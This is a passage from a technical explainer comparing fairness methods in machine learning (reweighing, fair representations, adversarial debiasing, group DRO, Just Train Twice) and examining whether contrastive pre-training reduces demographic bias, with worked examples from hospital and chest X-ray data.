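The exact threshold for the four-fifths rule is a balanced error rate of 1/2 − β/8, where β is the approval rate in the disadvantaged group. For an approval rate of 20%, the threshold is 47.5%. If the best possible predictor of group membership has a balanced error rate above 47.5%, no rule that approves 20% of the disadvantaged group can approve enough of the other group to break the four-fifths rule. In practice, a developer can only try particular predictors, and a stronger one might have an error rate below the threshold.

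Of these methods, this comes closest to literally "removing discriminatory signals", and it gives that phrase a testable meaning. However, the remover repairs inputs one at a time, so combinations of inputs can still reveal the group. For example, income and savings might each have the same distribution in both groups but rise together in only one of them. The researchers also had to drop unordered categories, such as types of occupation, from their experiments because these cannot be ranked. Unlike reweighing, the remover also requires each new applicant's group, because it uses the person's rank within that group.

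### Learned fair representations

A more flexible approach is to train an encoder to hide the group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, trace the idea to Zemel and colleagues, whose encoder had two competing goals: to keep information useful for prediction and to obscure membership of the protected group. In outline, training minimises

prediction loss + λ × group information in the representation.

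The method takes the records, their labels and each person's group, and produces a new representation of each person, on which someone can train a predictor in the usual way. Of the pre-processing methods, it most resembles contrastive pre-training because both produce an encoder, but contrastive pre-training lacks the second term.

Hiding the group limits how far any predictor that uses the representation can be from demographic parity. For any region of the representation space, we can compare the share of each group that falls inside it. The largest possible difference is the total variation distance between the groups. A yes-or-no predictor gives positive predictions in one region of the space, so the groups' rates of positive predictions cannot differ by more than this distance. If the distance is three percentage points, every later predictor will be within three points of demographic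 parity, even if the person training it ignores fairness.

A model can satisfy demographic parity and still be less accurate for one group. Zhao and Gordon show that similar representations lead to similar error rates only if outcomes are fairly predictable within each group and the best decision rule is about the same for both. If the same blood pressure reading means different things for younger and older patients, a representation that hides age could leave one group with more errors.

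The distance is also hard to measure for a representation made of many numbers. Developers often rely on a second model trained to predict the group from the representation, but even if that model fails, a more powerful one may succeed.

### Guarantees for later models

Whoever cleans a dataset often does not know who will use it or which models they will train. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) studies a data manager who transforms a dataset before passing it on to such users. Data fairness, the first of two approaches the paper distinguishes, makes the data themselves similar across groups. If the transformed inputs and labels are both independent of the protected attribute, the predictions of every model trained on them will be independent of it too.

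The authors argue that data fairness usually removes more information than necessary. They measure dependence by the highest correlation that any function of the data can have with any function of the protected attribute, which is 0 when the data and the attribute are independent. A model's predictions can never score higher on this measure than the data it uses, but they can score much lower. For example, chest X-rays might reveal a patient's sex through features that a model trained to detect broken ribs would not use. Data fairness would still erase those features, perhaps damaging useful parts of the image.

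The second approach, task-tailored fairness, reduces only the dependence that shows up in predictions for a particular task. This preserves more accuracy, but earlier methods of this kind came with no guarantee for other models. Example weights learned to make one neural network fairer might not help a different model. Sohn and colleagues derive sufficient conditions under which any model later trained on the transformed data also becomes fairer and remains accurate. In a small example with three types of regression model, their method balanced accuracy and fairness better than two data-fairness methods did.

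Developers who pre-train an encoder are in a similar position to the data manager, because one encoder can serve many later tasks. But to give the same assurance, pre-training would have to either hide group membership altogether or reduce its influence on a known task, and contrastive pre-training is not designed to do either. These guarantees also cover only models that use the transformed data as provided. If fine-tuning changes the encoder, the transformation changes too, and a guarantee about the original representation no longer applies.

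### The cost of demographic parity

Demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor when outcomes differ between groups, and Zhao and Gordon proved how large the errors must be. If a model satisfies demographic parity, then

error rate in group 0 + error rate in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

where p₀ and p₁ are the groups' base rates, the shares of people who have the outcome.

To prove this, let r be the rate of positive predictions, which demographic parity makes the same for both groups. If a group's base rate is p, the model must be wrong about at least |p − r| of the group. For groups with base rates p₀ and p₁, the two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₀ − r| + |p₁ − r|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁|.

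In MIMIC, mortality is 9.8% for patients under 65 and 16.0% for those 65 and older, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 6.2 percentage points, and at least one group must have an error rate of 3.1% or more. How the errors are split between the groups depends on how many deaths the model predicts.

| Predicted deaths in each group | Lowest possible error, under 65 | Lowest possible error, 65 and over |
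|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 0% | 6.2% |
| 12.9% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 16.0% | 6.2% | 0% |

In the first row, the model misses at least 6.2 of every 16 deaths among older patients, or 39%. In the last row, it wrongly predicts death for at least 6.2 of every 100 younger patients. Demographic parity allows both, although a doctor would probably consider the missed deaths much worse.

Overall accuracy may not show which group these errors fall on. About 45% of the MIMIC records come from patients under 65, so the option in the last row adds only 2.8 errors per 100 patients overall, the fewest of the three. Putting all the necessary errors on the smaller group generally achieves parity with the fewest errors overall.

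If the model only comes close to parity, the minimum total error falls by the size of the remaining gap. If the predicted death rates are two points apart, the errors must add up to at least 4.2 points. A perfect model would have a gap of 6.2 points and no errors.

The bound matters most for very accurate models. A model that predicts survival for everyone satisfies demographic parity, and its error rates add up to 25.8 points, far above the minimum of 6.2. A mediocre model may therefore be able to move closer to parity with little loss of accuracy. The bound does not apply to equalized odds, which a perfect model satisfies. Errors are also measured against the recorded labels, so if those labels are biased, some of the "errors" may be correct decisions. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* similarly notes that lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from reproducing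 discrimination.

### Penalties and limits on the gap

The simplest in-processing method adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × group gap.

Suppose a lender can choose between two models. The first has an error rate of 16% and a 20-point gap in true-positive rates, and the second has an error rate of 18% and a 5-point gap. Each model's total is its error rate plus λ times its gap. At λ = 0.1, the first model has the lower total (0.16 + 0.02 = 0.18, against 0.185). At λ = 0.2, the second model does (0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19, against 0.20). The developer has to supply each person's group during training, choose which gap to penalise and decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce it.

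The Prejudice Remover, for example, penalises dependence between predictions and the protected attribute, according to de Bodt and colleagues. It therefore aims mainly at demographic parity.

The penalty often has to use a substitute for the gap in approval rates. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps, but the number of approved applicants changes only when someone's score crosses the cut-off. Developers therefore penalise quantities that change more smoothly, such as the covariance between a model's scores and the protected attribute. The covariance is zero when both groups have the same average score, but their approval rates can still differ. If half of group A scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6, while everyone in group B scores 0.5, the averages match, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.55 would approve half of group A and nobody in group B.

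Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term. Its regularisation limits the model's complexity, so strengthening the regularisation might narrow a gap, widen it or leave it unchanged. Increasing λ, by contrast, directly increases the pressure to narrow the gap.

The reductions approach, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018, limits the gap instead of putting a price on it. The developer chooses a fairness measure and a tolerance ε, such as two percentage points, and the algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier within that tolerance:

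minimise error, subject to group gap ≤ ε.

The name comes from how the algorithm reduces this problem to a series of ordinary ones. It trains a classifier, checks which limits the classifier breaks, changes how heavily errors count for the affected groups and trains again. After many rounds, it combines the classifiers into a randomised one, which picks among them for each decision. A developer can use any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples, and the finished classifier doesn't need data on anyone's group. However, repeated training takes a lot of computation for a large network, and two identical applicants could receive different decisions because the choice of classifier is random. The limit also applies to the training data, so the gap may be wider for new people, especially in small groups.

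### Adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The predictor tries to predict the outcome, while the adversary tries to work out each person's group from the predictor's output. The predictor's objective rewards it for accurate predictions and for the adversary's mistakes:

predictor's loss = prediction loss − ρ × adversary's loss.

If the adversary can identify the group no better than chance, the model's predictions reveal little about the group, which moves them towards demographic parity. For equalized odds, the adversary must also receive the recorded outcome as input, because the aim is to hide the group among people with the same outcome. De Bodt and colleagues note that the framework covers both measures, as well as equal true-positive rates alone.

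The adversary can also take the representation as input instead of the final prediction, which makes the method a way to learn fair representations. Zhao and Gordon tested this version on 1994 US census data, using a network that predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. In these data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women did. They trained the adversary to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer and varied the adversary's weight, ρ.

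| Adversary's weight (ρ) | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

With ρ at 5, the gap in positive predictions was more than 80% smaller than without an adversary, and the overall error was 0.9 points higher. Raising ρ to 50 hardly narrowed the gap further but added another 3.5 points of error. The gap in error rates, which the method did not target, barely changed at any setting.

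The experiment also gives an example of passing the control test, since the target gap shrank as the researchers increased a setting. The 2024 study varied which layers to freeze, but fairness did not change in a similarly orderly way.

Adversarial debiasing has the same weakness as other methods that try to hide group membership, because it protects only against the adversary used in training. Zhao and Gordon point out that training against an adversary with limited capacity can achieve only approximate parity.

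### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Some methods aim to help the worst-served group, whether or not the gaps close. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss over all examples with the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over models: maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g).

Suppose that 90% of the examples belong to group A and the rest to group B. One model has an average loss of 0.10 on group A and 0.30 on group B, and another has 0.16 and 0.20. Ordinary training favors the first model because its overall average loss is lower (0.12 versus 0.164). Group DRO favors the second because its worst-group loss is lower (0.20 versus 0.30). The second model does worse on group A but, unlike in the levelling down on MIMIC, it does better on group B.

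Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that applying group DRO naively to large neural networks fails because these networks can fit their training data perfectly. The training loss then approaches zero in every group, so it no longer shows which group is worst served, even though the model may still do badly on new examples from one of them. When they combined group DRO with strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights or stopping training early, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks.

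Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, points out that Group DRO also needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. Nguyen instead trains the network on one part of the data, then retrains its classification layer on a separate part with an objective that protects the worst-performing group. This form of fine-tuning is an in-processing method because fairness is part of its objective.

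Sagawa and Hashimoto used regularisation together with an objective that already protected the worst group, so its importance supports the comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and in-processing less than it first appears to. Regularising an ordinary model can instead harm the worst group, and Just Train Twice depends on this effect.

### Just Train Twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) wanted to help the worst-served group without knowing anyone's group in the training data. They started from the observation that ordinary models, when sufficiently regularised or stopped early in training, learn the easy patterns that hold for most examples and make many of their errors in groups where those patterns fail. These errors can therefore help to locate badly served groups.

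The method has two stages. In the first, the developer trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training examples it gets wrong, called the error set E. In the second, the developer trains a new model in which each of these examples counts λ times:

loss = λ × (sum of losses over E) + (sum of losses over all other examples).

The researchers tried this on four tasks in which a label tends to occur with an unrelated feature. In Waterbirds, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model may learn to recognise the water. In CelebA, few of the men are blond, so a model that labels hair colour may rely on sex. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and models tend to rely on words such as "not". In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether online comments are toxic, and models tend to rely on mentions of groups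 such as Muslims. The researchers defined groups by the combination of label and feature, such as blond men or waterbirds on land.

| Accuracy in the worst-served group | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice achieved three quarters of group DRO's improvement without using group labels in training, but it lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. On CelebA, where the worst-served group was blond men, average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

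The researchers also checked why it worked, which is the kind of evidence needed for the mechanism test. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data but 19.1% of the error set, which included 87.5% of all the training images of waterbirds on land. When the researchers replaced each example in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit therefore came from giving more weight to the right groups, not to particular pictures.

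Stage one gives some reason to doubt that fine-tuning reduces bias through regularisation. On these tasks, limiting how closely an ordinary model fitted its labels left its errors concentrated in the minority groups, and the second stage had to correct this. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model may behave differently, since its encoder starts with patterns learned from unlabelled data, but regularisation alone is not a reason to expect smaller gaps between groups.

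Just Train Twice assumes that the labels are right. If a biased employer marked a capable woman as unsuitable and the first model disagreed, the method would put her in the error set and give the wrong label extra weight. Yfantidou and colleagues hoped that pre-training would limit the influence of biased labels, so Just Train Twice, the method they named as a comparison, addresses a different cause of unfairness.

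The error set can reflect rare outcomes as well as badly served groups. In Waterbirds, even waterbirds on water were 2.4 times as common in the error set as in the training data, probably because only 23% of the pictures show waterbirds. In MIMIC, where about 13% of patients died, the error set might contain deaths from every group. Giving those deaths more weight could help the model find patients at risk without narrowing the gaps between groups.

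### Access to the protected attribute

Just Train Twice trains without group labels but needs them in a smaller validation set, which the developer uses to choose when to stop training the first model and how much weight to give its errors. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, accuracy in the worst group fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are worse than ordinary training achieves when its settings are chosen to help the worst group. The validation set can be small, however. On Waterbirds, 119 examples with group labels kept worst-group accuracy at 86.9%, though with half as many it fell to 76.0%.

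An explicit fairness method can leave the protected attribute out of training, so pre-training could still resemble one even though it ignores race or sex. Just Train Twice is explicit because developers choose its settings to help the worst-served group. By the same reasoning, a developer who tried several ways of freezing a pre-trained encoder and kept the one with the smallest gap between groups on validation data would also be using an explicit method. Any improvement would then come partly from that choice, not from pre-training alone.

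The table compares what each method needs with what it controls. "Validation" refers only to choosing settings, since measuring a group gap requires knowing people's groups with any method.

| Method | Group needed in training? | Group needed in validation? | Group needed for new cases? | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No | No | Difference in positive labels between groups in the training data |
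| Disparate impact remover | Yes | To choose λ | Yes | Difference between groups in each input |
| Learned fair representations | Yes | To choose λ | Usually not | Group information in the representation |
| Gap penalty | Yes | To choose λ | No | The chosen gap, or a smooth substitute for it |
| Reductions | Yes | To check the limit on new data | No | The chosen gap, up to a set limit |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | To choose ρ | No | How well an adversary can identify the group |
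| Group DRO | Yes | To choose the regularisation | No | Loss in the worst-served group |
| Just Train Twice | No | Yes | No | Error in the worst-served group, through the first model's mistakes |
| Contrastive pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning | No | No | No | No group measure |

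## What pre-training discards and what it keeps

The contrastive pre-training loss has no term for gaps between groups, but pre-training might still remove group information as a side effect. One MIMIC record contains 3,648 values (76 inputs over 48 hours), and the encoder in the 2024 study reduced these to 96. The lost detail might have included information that revealed a patient's race or sex. The encoder's training loss determines which information it keeps.

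### The contrastive loss

Yfantidou and colleagues used a loss called NT-Xent, or normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. The name comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, who used the loss in SimCLR, a method for images that others later adapted to health signals. It works as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of N records and makes two altered copies of each. The encoder and projection head turn each of the 2N copies into a list of numbers, z.
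2. For one copy, i, the software measures the cosine similarity between its list and every other copy's list. The similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. It divides each similarity by a setting called the temperature, τ, and applies a softmax, which turns the results into shares that add up to 1. The 2N − 1 other copies are the candidates for these shares.
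4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the share that goes to j, the other copy of the same record.

As a formula,

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every copy k except i itself.

Suppose there are three candidates. The true partner has a similarity of 0.9 and the others have 0.5 and 0.1. With τ = 0.5, the partner's share is 61% and the loss is 0.50. With τ = 0.1, the partner's share rises to 98% and the loss falls to 0.02. Training adjusts the encoder and the projection head to lower the average loss over all the copies.

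The loss therefore falls whenever the encoder makes a record's two copies easier to match. Encoding signs of either illness or the patient's sex can make them easier to match.

### How group information lowers the loss

Augmentation trains an encoder to ignore what varies between two copies of one input. But a patient's sex and race are the same in both copies, so a feature that reveals them can help the encoder match the copies.

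Suppose a copy has 128 candidates, 64 from each of two groups, and exactly one is its partner. An encoder that has learned nothing gives each candidate a share of 1/128, so the loss is log 128 = 4.85 (natural log). Suppose instead that the encoder records only the group, placing everyone in group A at one point and everyone in group B at the opposite point. At a low temperature, each of the 64 candidates in the partner's group then gets a share of almost 1/64. The loss drops to about log 64 = 4.16, even though the encoder has learned nothing about anyone's health.

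The saving of 0.69 is one seventh of the original loss. Picking one record out of 128 takes seven yes-or-no answers, and group membership supplies one of them. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, give a bound that expresses this as information:

information shared by the two copies ≥ log K − loss,

where K is the number of candidates. In the example, the right-hand side is 4.85 − 4.16 = 0.69, or one bit, which is exactly the information in a division into two equal groups.

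The batches in the 2024 study had 128 records, so each copy had 255 candidates. With two equal groups, encoding only the group would cut the loss from log 255 = 5.54 to log 127 = 4.84, a reduction of 0.70. With unequal groups, the loss would fall more for records in the smaller group. If that group made up a tenth of the candidates, the loss would fall by 2.30 for its records and by only 0.11 for the rest.

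An encoder may not need group information, though. Knowing the group still lowers the loss by 0.69 if other features have narrowed the candidates to four from each group, but it makes no difference if they have already identified the partner. Two days of measurements might identify most patients without sex or race. The loss therefore sometimes rewards group information and never penalises it, whereas the adversarial methods described earlier do penalise it.

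Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem with colour. When cropping was the only augmentation, two crops of one photograph usually had similar colours, and colour alone was enough to tell photographs apart. They suggested that networks could use this shortcut instead of learning about the objects. Randomly distorting the colours made the shortcut less reliable. The accuracy of a linear probe rose from 59.6% to 63.2% as they increased the distortion from one eighth of its standard strength to full strength. Blocking a group shortcut in the same way would require an augmentation that changes the signs of group membership.

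### Masked prediction

Masked prediction, another common kind of pre-training, hides part of an input and trains the model to fill it in from the rest. Language models learn this way from hidden words, and Ill and colleagues used hidden hospital measurements. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a broader family of methods that predict one part of an observation from another, such as the future from the past.

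This objective rewards whatever helps predict the missing part. Suppose a blood measurement averages 15 in men and 13 in women, with a variance of 1 within each sex, and the data contain equal numbers of both. With no information about the patient, a model does best by predicting 14, and its average squared error is 2. If it correctly infers the patient's sex from the visible measurements, it can predict 15 or 13, which halves the error to 1.

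Encoding sex would not help a model predict the hidden values if sex made no difference to them, or if the visible measurements already predicted them perfectly. A model trained with masked prediction can therefore ignore a stable characteristic that is unrelated to the missing data, while one trained with contrastive learning may use it to tell records apart. Neither objective penalizes encoding a protected attribute that is useful.

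### Content and style

Von Kügelgen and colleagues worked out mathematically what an ideal encoder keeps. In their model, hidden variables generate each input. The variables that augmentation never changes are the content, and those it may change are the style. If augmentation alters only the colours in a photograph, for example, the type of object is content and its colour is style.

They considered an encoder g that minimises

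E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x is an input, x̃ is its altered copy and E is the average over all such pairs. The first term is small when the two copies have similar representations. H is entropy, which is higher when the representations of different inputs are more spread out. Subtracting it stops the encoder from giving every input the same representation. With very many candidates, the contrastive loss approximates this objective.

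They proved that the ideal encoder keeps all of the content and nothing else. An encoder that used style would give the two copies different representations, and one that dropped some of the content would have less information for spreading the representations out. If sex and race are hidden variables that shape the input, they are content, because augmentation does not change them. The ideal encoder would therefore preserve them completely.

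The proof has demanding assumptions:

- The hidden variables are continuous, all combinations of them are possible, and the input determines their values through a smooth, reversible process.
- Augmentation leaves the content exactly as it was and gives every style variable some chance of changing.
- The representation has as many numbers as there are content variables.
- Training has unlimited data and finds the best possible encoder.

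Race and sex are usually recorded as categories, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The size of the representation also matters in practice. In simulations, an encoder whose representation had too few dimensions learned a mixture of the content variables, while one with too many also stored some style information.

Making an attribute count as style may not hide it. In another set of simulations, von Kügelgen and colleagues tested how well five content variables and five style variables could each be predicted from the representation. They measured this with R², the share of variation that a prediction explains. R² was at least 0.98 for content in every case. For style, it was about 0.07 when all variables were independent, but 0.80 when content influenced style. Similarly, even if an augmentation scrambled every direct sign of a patient's age, their approximate age could still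 be predicted from the illnesses the encoder kept.

Real encoders can also lose content that they should keep according to the theorem. The researchers tested this with computer-generated pictures of seven types of object, such as teapots and dragons. Cropping never changes the type of object, but when large crops were the only augmentation, the score for identifying the type from the representation was 0.28. The score for the background colour was 1.00, which suggests that the encoder had matched pictures by their backgrounds. When the researchers added colour distortion, the background score fell to 0.01 and the object score rose to 0.97.

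An encoder might discard sex or race if other information makes the records easier to match. This gives some support to the idea that pre-training reduces bias implicitly, but the effect would depend on the dataset and the augmentations, so a developer could not assume it.

Pre-training can also keep information that the loss discourages, because developers usually discard the projection head, the part of the network where the loss applies. Chen and colleagues added random rotation to their augmentations, then trained small networks to detect which rotation they had applied. These networks were right 25.6% of the time when given the projection head's output, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, but 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's representation. An augmentation that removed sex from the projection head's output could therefore still leave it in the encoder's representation.

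### Choosing what the copies share

Tian and colleagues asked which pairs of copies, or views, are best for a given task. They proposed that the views should share everything relevant to the task and as little else as possible:

minimise I(v₁; v₂), subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The views are v₁ and v₂, the original input is x, and the label is y. They proved that these views give the best representation for the task if the encoders are "minimal sufficient", which means the encoders keep what the views share and discard the rest.

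If race had no connection with the outcome, the ideal views would not share information about it. But designing such views requires knowing the task, and ordinary pre-training usually happens before the task is known. The proof also defines relevance by the recorded label, so if biased doctors had under-diagnosed one racial group, race would help predict their diagnoses, and the ideal views might have to preserve it.

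To see what happens when views share several features, the researchers made videos of a handwritten digit moving across a photograph. They controlled what the two views had in common, then trained linear classifiers on the frozen representation. Digits and backgrounds each had ten classes, so guessing would give an error rate of about 90%.

| Shared by the two views | Error in identifying the digit | Error in identifying the background |
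|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Digit and background | 88.2% | 53.9% |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% |

When the views shared both the digit and the background, the encoder learned about the background and almost nothing about the digit. The researchers suggested that the background made the views easier to match because it contained more information. An encoder trained on hospital data might likewise learn signs of illness at the expense of signs of race, or the reverse, but only the first would look like bias mitigation.

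When Tian and colleagues strengthened their cropping and colour augmentations, accuracy first rose and then fell, because the views eventually stopped sharing information that the task needed. The augmentations in the health study carry a similar risk. An encoder that completely ignored whether a signal was upside down could not tell rising from falling blood pressure, which could make predictions worse for every group.

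### The information-bottleneck argument

For their hypothesis that pre-training acts as an information bottleneck, Yfantidou and colleagues cited Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). A bottleneck compresses an input X into a representation T while keeping what T reveals about a label Y. It minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where a larger β puts more weight on predicting the label. If race told us nothing about Y, an ideal bottleneck would have no reason to keep it.

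Contrastive pre-training, however, has no label Y. The closest substitute is the other copy of the record, and a bottleneck that keeps what the copies share can keep race because they share it. Using the real label would not guarantee the removal of protected attributes either. In MIMIC, for example, age helps predict death, so a bottleneck could keep it.

It is also uncertain whether ordinary training compresses information this way. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that small supervised networks with 12 yes-or-no inputs first learned to fit the labels, then discarded information about the inputs for most of their training. These networks used tanh, a function that flattens out at both ends. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) reviews later experiments in which tanh networks compressed their inputs but networks using ReLU, a function with no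 upper limit, did not. The encoder in the health study used ReLU.

Others have found compression in ReLU networks by measuring it differently. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that compression does not require an activation function that flattens out, although the amount of compression varies between functions. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) argues that modern image networks compress too. However, *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that the compression phase does not hold in general.

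Even strong compression might not remove a protected attribute. Sex takes only one bit to record, so a representation could lose almost everything else about a patient and still contain it. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) explains that a representation can be small and useful and still disclose sensitive information. Perfect privacy is the separate requirement that the representation be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute.

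Compression can still be useful in a fairness method alongside an explicit fairness term, which takes the protected attribute into account. *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-view Information Bottleneck* (2025) combines the two in a method for network data. Removing the compression made the demographic parity gap nearly four times as large on one dataset, and removing the fairness term widened the gap by over 30% on another.

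### The case for leaving out labels

The best argument for the 2024 claim is that an encoder that never receives labels cannot learn label bias from them. If a hospital had wrongly recorded every sick woman as healthy, contrastive pre-training on the same measurements would still produce the same encoder, while a supervised network would learn the errors from the start. Tian and colleagues similarly say that relying less on labelled data may reduce the biases that human annotators introduce.

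This holds only if pre-training doesn't use the labels at all. Labels can still influence it indirectly if developers choose pre-training settings by how well the finished model predicts them. Yfantidou and colleagues chose settings such as batch size and learning rate by how the model performed on validation data. This is a much weaker influence than training on the labels, but it means the encoder is not completely independent of them.

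Faulty measurements and unbalanced samples still affect the encoder, and human judgement can too. If doctors order fewer tests for one group, the missing results in the data reflect the same judgement that can bias a label. Tian and colleagues warn that uncurated data may contain errors and biases that curators would have found. They also describe their own views of the data as "not bias free", because each choice of view hides some properties and reveals others.

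Label bias can also return once the developer trains a classifier on the representation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same symptoms, and 80 in each group have a disease. The hospital recorded the disease in all 80 of those men but only 40 of those women.

If the frozen representation encodes sex, the classifier can learn a risk of 80% for men and 40% for women. With a cut-off of 50%, it would flag every man and no women. If the representation contained no information about sex, the classifier could learn only a single risk of 60% for all 200 patients. It would then flag everyone at a cut-off of 50% and nobody at 70%. The labels would still be wrong, but the classifier would no longer treat men and women differently.

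Pre-training without labels therefore keeps label bias out of the encoder, but not out of the finished model. If the encoder is frozen, whether bias in later labels can affect groups differently depends on how much group information the representation contains. That amount has to be measured in real encoders.

### Augmentations chosen to hide race

Augmentation can make group information harder to find when researchers choose it for that purpose. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, suspected that chest X-ray models were using signs of race, age and sex as shortcuts. They randomly rotated, slanted and shrank the images and applied a fisheye effect. Their main dataset had 194,359 X-rays from 44,953 patients, and the task was to detect ten findings, such as oedema (fluid in the lungs).

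The researchers first trained models to identify each patient's race, age group and sex, with and without the distortions. They then trained models to detect the ten findings and measured how error rates differed between groups.

| | AUC for identifying the attribute, original images | AUC, distorted images | Error-rate disparity, original training | Error-rate disparity, distorted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
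| Race | 0.94–0.95 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Age | 0.80–0.97 | 0.58–0.84 | 0.208 | 0.179 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.027 | 0.021 |

Disparities in error rate fell by 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. The 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped heavily. For race, the interval was 0.010 to 0.100 with the original images and 0.007 to 0.097 with the distorted ones. Some other disparities grew, including the differences in AUC between age groups and between the sexes. The distortions also reduced accuracy slightly, with the average AUC for the findings falling from 0.744 to 0.724.

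The results across attributes don't fit the shortcut explanation well. The distortions made race much harder to identify but barely changed the racial disparity in errors. Sex remained almost perfectly identifiable, yet the disparity between sexes fell by the largest percentage. The researchers did find less demographic information in the models trained to detect the findings from distorted images, but the table gives little reason to think that hiding more of an attribute reduces its disparity more.

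The error-rate disparity fell more for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, by 53% for age and 31% for sex. But this evidence is weaker because the test set had only 243 scans.

Wang and colleagues also compared their distortions with six existing approaches: balancing the groups in the training data, training a separate model for each group, adversarial training, two penalties for differences between groups, and a constrained training method called FairALM. The distortions performed about as well overall, and no method was consistently best across measures and groups. The distortions had the practical advantage of not needing anyone's race, age or sex during training. Adding them to the existing methods reduced disparities further. The researchers also applied them to a finished model by averaging its predictions over 12 distorted copies of each image, which lowered the racial disparity in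 error rates from 0.055 to 0.047.

These supervised models learned from diagnostic labels while training on the distorted images, so the study is evidence about augmentation, not about learning without labels. Wang and colleagues also chose the distortions to reduce disparities, so theirs is an explicit fairness method even though it needs no group labels. The same distortions might not have the same effect in contrastive pre-training. A classifier could still identify race from the distorted X-rays with an AUC of at least 0.71, so the two copies of an image would still share clues to the patient's race, which an encoder could use to lower its loss.

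## Demographic information in pre-trained models

The contrastive loss allows an encoder to keep information about a person's race or sex but does not require it to. Researchers have therefore tested pre-trained encoders for this information, mostly with linear probes and association tests.

### Linear probes

To look for a protected attribute, researchers train a linear probe to predict it from an encoder's frozen representations. With two groups, A and B, the probe calculates

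P(group A) = σ(w · z + b),

where z is the representation, w contains one weight for each number in it, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. Training changes only w and b. The researchers then test the probe on other people, and an AUC near 1 means that the attribute is easy to read from the representation.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) probed three encoders with X-rays of 15,000 patients from the public CheXpert dataset. DINOv2 and RAD-DINO learned from images alone, and BiomedCLIP learned by matching images with text.

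| Encoder | Pre-training data | AUC for age | AUC for race | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images and text | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | Ordinary photographs | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

RAD-DINO's pre-training data included CheXpert, which may have raised its scores, but its AUC for predicting sex was also 1.00 on a second dataset. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a similar probe of the chest X-ray model CheXzero with three radiologists and concluded that the model encoded demographic information beyond human levels.

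The amount of demographic information varies between encoders. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) compares five models on the same brain scans, using a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) instead of a linear probe. Depending on the model, the random forest identified sex with a balanced accuracy of 68% to 91% on one dataset and 69% to 95% on another. Guessing would give 50%.

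A linear probe can also miss information in a representation. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is −1 for half of group A, +1 for the other half and 0 for everyone in group B. A linear probe ranks half of group A above group B and half below it, so its AUC is 0.5, but a small neural network could separate the groups perfectly. Similarly, in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), linear probes could not identify race from some models' representations, while a small neural network could.

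### Association tests

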